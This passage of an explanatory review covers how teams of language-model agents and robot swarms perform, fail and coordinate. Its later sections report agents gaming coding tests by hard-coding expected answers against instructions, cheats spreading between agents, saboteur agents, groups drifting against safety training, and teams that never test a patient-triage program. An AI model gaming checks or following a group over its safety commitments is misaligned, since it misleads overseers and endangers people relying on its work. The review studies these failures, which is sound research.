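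On the same task, adding a second agent helped more than doubling the session length. Extending a lone agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its mean score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing notes for 6 hours, the same number of agent-hours, raised the mean by 5.4 points.

Wang and colleagues matched budgets in agent-hours, not tokens, but they also compared costs in dollars. They gave the small model's teams the same money as five separate attempts by the stronger GPT-5.6-sol, and the teams won on four of eight tasks. With a better model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks the model already did well on, which fits the falling returns described above.

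These results differ from Tran and Kiela's partly because the tasks differ. A question that a model can answer in a few thousand tokens leaves little for a teammate to discover. But an agent that has worked on the same program for six hours may be stuck, and another agent's notes can give it a new approach. The longer tasks also came with an automatic scorer, so a team that went wrong wasted only its share of the budget. Without a scorer, someone would have to choose the best of the ten results.

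### Chosen roles and assigned roles

Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which one agent assigned the work, and these did worse than teams of peers. In the programming experiment, self-organised teams were slower than a single agent, but those agents had to divide one job and could overwrite each other's files. In Wang and colleagues' teams, each agent had its own workspace and its own complete solution, so duplicated effort wasted some computation without breaking anything.

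Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, varied how much freedom the agents had more systematically, in about 25,000 task runs with 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, and a language model scored the answers from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | How agents get their roles | 8 agents, GPT-4.1 mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
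|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each chooses in turn, after reading all earlier agents' finished work | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each announces a plan, then chooses | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Shared | All choose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not reported |

The sequential teams beat the coordinated ones by 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by about 12% with two open-weight models. The freest arrangement, in which all agents chose at once, came last, and a coordinator beat it by 27%. Agents that choose simultaneously duplicate each other's roles. The last-place finish conflicts with the paper's title, which suggests that freedom gave the sequential teams their advantage.

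The comparison also changes two things at once. Sequential agents choose their own roles and read everything their predecessors wrote, while the coordinator's agents work in parallel without seeing each other's results. The gain may therefore come mostly from reading finished work. A separate test of free against fixed roles supports this, since it found much smaller effects. Free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% and lowered the weaker GLM-5's by 9.6%.

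Dochkina did not include a single-agent baseline. A natural one would have been one agent making sixteen passes over its own draft, which is close to sixteen agents taking turns to read and extend the same text. Increasing the number of agents from 64 to 256 did not significantly change quality, but those tests used the simplest tasks, where scores were already about 0.96 out of 1. At 256 agents, about 45% chose not to contribute.

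### Copies of one model

If all the agents run on the same model, a single agent can play each of them in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) makes this argument formally. At each step of a team's work, the model writes a reply to some instructions and text, so a single agent that receives the same instructions and text will produce the same replies with the same probabilities. It can also be cheaper, because a provider can store the results of processing text the model has already read, whereas separate agents each have to process the shared text again.

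In tests with GPT-4o mini on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, the single agent performed about as well as the teams it imitated, at lower cost. The argument does not extend to speed, because one agent has to play the parts one after another. It also assumes that the whole history fits comfortably in one conversation, which is reasonable for a short series of steps but not for 12 hours of work by ten agents.

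### Can a diverse group beat the best individuals?

Interchangeable units may have a deeper weakness, which is that they all get stuck in the same place. Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about this in 2004. In their model, a group looks for the best of a set of solutions. Each member starts from the solution that the last one reached and improves it if possible, and the group stops when nobody can improve it further. Suppose there are four solutions and two kinds of solver:

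| Starting solution | Value | Where solver 1 ends | Where solver 2 ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | D | A |
| B | 2 | D | B |
| C | 3 | C | D |
| D | 4 | D | D |

If every starting point is equally likely, solver 1 averages 3.75 alone and solver 2 averages 2.75. A team of two copies of solver 1 still averages 3.75, because both get stuck at C. A team with one of each always reaches D and scores 4.

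The theorem generalises this. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that for any solution short of the best, some solver can improve on it, and that one kind of solver is best on average. If a large enough pool of solvers is drawn at random, with repeats, a random group from the pool will beat an equally large group of its best individual performers. This result is often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

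The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem's conclusion does little more than restate its assumptions. In a large pool the best kind of solver appears many times, so the group of "best performers" consists entirely of copies of it and gets stuck wherever one copy would. The random group almost certainly contains every kind of solver, and the theorem assumes that one of them can always make progress. Thompson concluded that the theorem doesn't support claims about real teams, where the ablest members differ from one another and the group may not always be able to improve.

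Thompson's objection applies to language models in two ways. First, a group of copies of one language model already has some diversity, because each copy samples its words partly at random. Second, a group in Hong and Page's model never accepts a worse solution, but a group of language models often cannot reliably identify the better answer, so a weak member can make the result worse.

### Mixed teams of language models

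*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) proposed having several different models each write an answer and another model combine the answers into one. Using only open-weight models, this method beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges how well answers follow everyday instructions.

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gain came from using different models or just from having several answers. They replaced the six models that wrote answers with six samples from the strongest one, and kept the same model to combine them. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 65.7% for the single-model version and 59.1% for the mixture. Both versions combined six answers, so the number of attempts does not explain the difference.

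They then chose three small models that should have suited a mixture, since one was best at knowledge questions, another at reasoning about code and the third at mathematics. Six copies of the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried on every test. The margin over the best mixture was only 0.1 percentage points on knowledge questions (69.0% against 68.9%), but 3.8 on code (50.8% against 47.0%). This comparison requires knowing in advance which specialist suits each question. When the three kinds of question were mixed together and the copies all had to come from one model, the two best mixtures won, but by less than half a point.

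Across more than 70 combinations of models and settings, Li and colleagues found that both the average quality of the answers and their diversity improved the result, with quality having the larger effect on all three tests. In another experiment, they combined 30 answers from one model, then added answers from a second. A second model of similar ability raised accuracy by about 2%, while one about five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%. Diversity helped when it did not lower quality much. These models are small and date from 2024, but the trade-off doesn't depend on their size.

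Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web browsing, most of them pairing a strong model with a weaker one from the same company. On average, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher, a difference small enough to be noise. In all three direct comparisons, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers, by 2 to 5 points.

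Mixing strong and cheap models can still save money. Samway and D'souza (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that teams outperformed solo agents on difficult software projects but cost three to seven times as much, so their basic comparison does not match budgets. A mixed team of 17 agents came within 1.4 points of a team of five strong agents at 70% lower cost. A strong lead with cheap planners achieved 47.5% of the gain of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the additional cost, but using cheap models to write the code made the results worse.

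## What happens when members fail or copy each other

Comparisons at a matched budget assume that every member does its job. One of the oldest arguments for swarms is that the group should survive the loss of any member because none is essential. Winfield and Nembrini pointed out in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers assert this more often than they support it with analysis. Bjerknes and Winfield later tested it in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* by making robots fail on purpose.

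### Dead robots and half-working ones

The swarm consisted of ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that had to travel together to an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light was reaching it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots shaded by others did. A robot that had not needed to dodge anyone for 2.5 seconds turned back towards the middle of the group. These rules make the group drift towards the beacon, but only if there are at least five robots, and a single robot can't find the beacon.

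A robot that loses power becomes an obstacle that the others steer around. If its motors fail but its infrared signals keep working, it does much more harm, because its neighbours still treat it as part of the group and keep turning back towards it. The table shows how long the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind, averaged over ten runs.

| Failure | Time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if the failed robot did not slow the swarm | 328 seconds |
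| One robot dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors and live signals | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors and live signals | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs that succeeded |

In the other four runs with two stuck robots, the swarm broke down completely. Even in the successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the stuck ones.

Bjerknes and Winfield then modelled how reliability changes with the size of the swarm. Suppose a swarm of N robots needs at least k working ones. Each robot is still working after time t with probability p = e^(−t/M), where M is the average time before a robot fails. The chance that enough robots are working is

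R = Σ C(N, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(N − i), summed over i from k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. They set M at 8 hours, a figure from failure records for 13 robots of other makes. For ten robots that need five, R is above 99% after 100 minutes and about 92% after 200. In this version adding robots always helps, because the swarm still needs only five.

But the swarm also has to get clear of each stuck robot, and that takes longer in a larger swarm. The swarm's speed falls as 1/√N and its diameter grows as √N, so the time to get clear grows in proportion to N. Based on the trials, that time is about 88 seconds multiplied by N. The trials also suggest that a swarm can cope if no more than a tenth of its robots are stuck, so Bjerknes and Winfield set k to 0.9N. The table applies their model to four swarm sizes.

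| Robots | Time to get clear | Failures the swarm can take | Expected failures in that time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 0.3 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4 | 4.6 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 8 | 17 | 0.5% |

In a swarm of N robots, each robot has to keep working for a time that grows with N, so the expected number of failures grows roughly as N². The number of failures the swarm can tolerate grows only as N, and the expected failures overtake it at about 33 robots. More reliable robots postpone the problem to larger swarms. If robots run for an average of 24 hours before failing, a swarm of 70 is 90% reliable, the same as a swarm of 20 whose robots average 8 hours.

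The exact figures depend on bold assumptions. The 10% rule comes from trials with ten robots, and in the model every failure is the worst kind. The argument also applies only to what Bjerknes and Winfield call team work, where the result depends on robots interacting. If each robot can do the job alone, such as carrying small objects to a nest, a swarm that loses a tenth of its robots should lose about a tenth of its output.

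Some researchers have concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which robots detect failed neighbours and deal with them. Detection is hard when the failed robot still signals normally. A more recent study, *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), avoids part of this problem by dealing with faults before they become failures. It reports results as good as or better than waiting for the failure in almost all the cases tested.

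### Members that mislead

A robot with dead motors misleads its neighbours by accident. Computer scientists plan for a worse case, called a Byzantine fault, in which a faulty member can send any message to anyone. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues proved that the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the total, so a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones.

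Three generals can't reliably agree on an order if one of them is a traitor. Suppose A sends an order to B and C, who then compare what they received. B received "attack", but C reports receiving "retreat". Either A sent two different orders or C is lying, and B can't tell which. Adding a fourth general, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each collect three reports of A's order and follow the majority. If A is the traitor, all three hold the same reports and make the same choice. If C is the traitor, B and D still each have two true reports out of three.

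The bound specifies when a suitable procedure exists, but language-model agents may not follow one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 within 50 rounds. Every agent saw all the proposals, and none had a reason to prefer one number over another. Of 600 runs without a faulty member, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it was lower in larger groups. Merely mentioning possible saboteurs in the prompt cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

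Berdoz and colleagues then added real saboteurs to eight honest agents. A single saboteur made agreement collapse, although a group of nine can in theory tolerate two. The group usually failed because it ran out of time, and the saboteurs rarely led it to a false result.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found a similar failure and a simple remedy. Fifteen honest agents, running on a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, played much the same game. Before an agent saw the proposals, a program sorted them and discarded the f lowest and the f highest. One test fixed f at six to represent designers who know only an upper limit on the number of saboteurs.

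| Saboteurs | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the difference is large. In other tests the filter kept working with more saboteurs than the 3f + 1 bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that their saboteurs always pushed towards extreme numbers, which the filter removes. A saboteur whose numbers stayed within the honest agents' range could get past it.

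Both games were easier than the generals' problem because a saboteur had to send everyone the same message. All the agents had the same list of proposals, so a program that took the middle value could have finished the game in one round. These models are small, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But designers who need a group to agree on a number or a vote can use ordinary code to tally the answers, whatever model the agents run on.

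### Agreement that nobody asked for

More capable models agree much more readily, at least when there are only two options. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) assigned one meaningless letter to half the agents in a group and another to the rest. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others and their letters, then chose again. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

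In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents all ended up on the same letter in each of 20 runs, within about ten choices per agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Let m be the share of agents on the first letter minus the share on the second. For almost every model, the probability that an agent chooses the first letter was close to

P(m) = ½ · [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the "majority force". The same equation describes how atoms in a magnet line up with one another.

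Suppose 60% of a group has the first letter, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, an agent chooses that letter 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks. If β is 3, the agent chooses it 77% of the time, and the majority grows. If β is 1, the agent chooses it about 60% of the time, which leaves the split roughly unchanged, so a lasting majority can form only when β is above 1.

Complete agreement needs a stronger force β. Even in a unanimous group, each agent picks the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N · e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. Keeping that number below one requires a β above ½ · ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

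For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. The evidence is weakest for the largest groups, since the preprint reports only one full run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents.

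De Marzo and colleagues found that the limit rises with a model's general ability, and they compare it with the size of informal human groups, which is a few hundred people. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers the more modest explanation that agents recognise a strong majority in a list of any length but get worse at recognising a slight one as the list grows. However, De Marzo and colleagues saw no major differences between models in simple counting tasks. De Marzo said in an interview with Öz (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026) that the results showed only a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

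Following the majority is useful when any choice will do, such as a format for file names, but it is a problem when one choice is wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes two follow-up studies by members of the same team. In one, models that could always match lines of equal length on their own began to answer wrongly when a prompt said that other participants had chosen the wrong line. In the other, groups of 50 agents sometimes settled on positions that went against their safety training. A few stubborn agents could push a group into such a position, and the group kept it after they had gone.

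### A preference that no member has

A group can also favour an option that none of its members prefers. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents met in random pairs and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five meetings, and their prompts didn't mention a larger group. Populations of 24 agents still settled on one letter with all four models tested, within 15 rounds for three of them.

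Some letters won far more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference even over 10,000 choices. By its third meeting, the same agent chose M about 56% of the time. The difference came from agents whose first two meetings had both failed:

| First meeting | Second meeting | Next choice |
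|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M, 85% of the time |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q, 45% of the time |

The two histories are mirror images, so an unbiased agent would choose Q in the second case as often as it chose M in the first. M gains a slight lead, so later agents meet it more often, succeed with it more often and keep using it.

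Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone depended on the model and on which letter the population already used, ranging from 2% with Llama 3 70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 populations that began on Q moved to M without any such agents. Laboratory experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%.

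Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended this work to larger populations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. According to a summary from City St George's, the London university where some of the team work, every population became predictable once it was large enough, but the size needed ranged from two agents to around ten thousand. For one pair of words, Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay", a reversal that tests on five or fewer agents would miss.

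### Nobody checks the whole

Unlike the games above, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents work to do. In a scenario with lives at stake, teams of Claude models had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of the cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of the cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals.

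In each team, a manager split the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's, by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's performance on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its performance on the other.

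Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. They had a language model read every agent's record to see whether anyone tested the finished program on real data, whether anyone noticed that it was missing patients, and whether anyone tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three behaviours were rarer in teams. On average across the models, a single agent's catch rate was 24 points higher than a team's, but the gap fell to 4 points after adjusting for these three behaviours.

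This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because runs in which somebody tested the program may have differed in other ways. The link was also weaker for the recommender, where only Opus 4.7 showed it consistently. "Less safe" here means a different compromise between two impossible goals, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's compromise as the right one. All the agents had the same goals, unlike those in *Worse Together*, which served separate users.

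Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. These included having agents review one another's code, adding a group chat, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. Two changes worked best in combination:

1. The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file.
2. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and gave it to every coder.

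Together, the safety lead and the document brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task with all five models. They did nearly as well on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind the single agent. The lead helped mainly by getting somebody to test the program and fix it. The document hardly affected testing but seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own modules. Adding a safety lead has a drawback for a swarm, because the lead is not interchangeable with the other members.

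### Copying a colleague's shortcut

Agents that see a lot of one another's work have a different problem from the coders in the sepsis teams, who saw too little of the whole. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer. Vaid told the agents not to do this, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

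Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents didn't need an example to start cheating, since 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after being told in a single sentence that code that passed the tests would be accepted.

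Marking a cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and any cheat, accepted or not, shows them code that passes the test. The results fit both, since agents copied rejected cheats often and accepted ones more often.

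The record works much like an ant trail. Accepting a cheat reinforces it, but rejecting it does not erase it, because the code stays where the next agent will find it. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

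Warnings from honest agents worked if they came early. When a team's record included one cheater and had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Models respond to cheats very differently. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so neither result is a sound basis for ranking the companies. Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents and found that on several hard tasks cheating continued after the original cheater had left. An agent's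 skill matters as well as its willingness to cheat, because agents that can often solve a problem honestly add clean solutions to the pool, so cheats make up a smaller share of it.

### Are narrow agents safer?

Meyerson and colleagues argue that the tiny steps in MAKER make agents easier to audit and less able to collude, because each agent has so little information.

Vaid's results support part of this. MAKER's voters have no shared record of one another's answers, so a shortcut can't spread through one. Short memories also seem to help. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they stayed in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

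However, isolation doesn't stop identical agents from going wrong in the same way. If most copies of a model would take a forbidden shortcut, that shortcut will usually win the vote, just as a shared mistake does.

The sepsis teams show a more serious gap in the argument. Their coders were narrow agents too, and an auditor who checked one module at a time could have approved all eight while the finished program missed patients. In the Towers of Hanoi, the whole solution is right if every move follows the strategy, but most software isn't guaranteed to be safe just because its parts are. Narrow agents also can't refuse a harmful job they can't recognise. Srinivasan and colleagues cite work by Erik Jones and others showing that people can combine individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither model does reliably alone.

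Meyerson and colleagues' argument therefore fits groups whose members work in isolation on steps that a program can check, under a plan that someone has checked as a whole. It doesn't cover teams that divide up a product, where someone has to test the result, or teams that build on a shared record, where one bad example can reach everyone. Even where it fits best, the argument is untested, because the MAKER experiments measured errors in a puzzle and gave the agents no reason to collude. A direct test would give the same task, with a tempting shortcut, to isolated voters and to a team with a shared record, and count how often the shortcut ends up in each group's final result.
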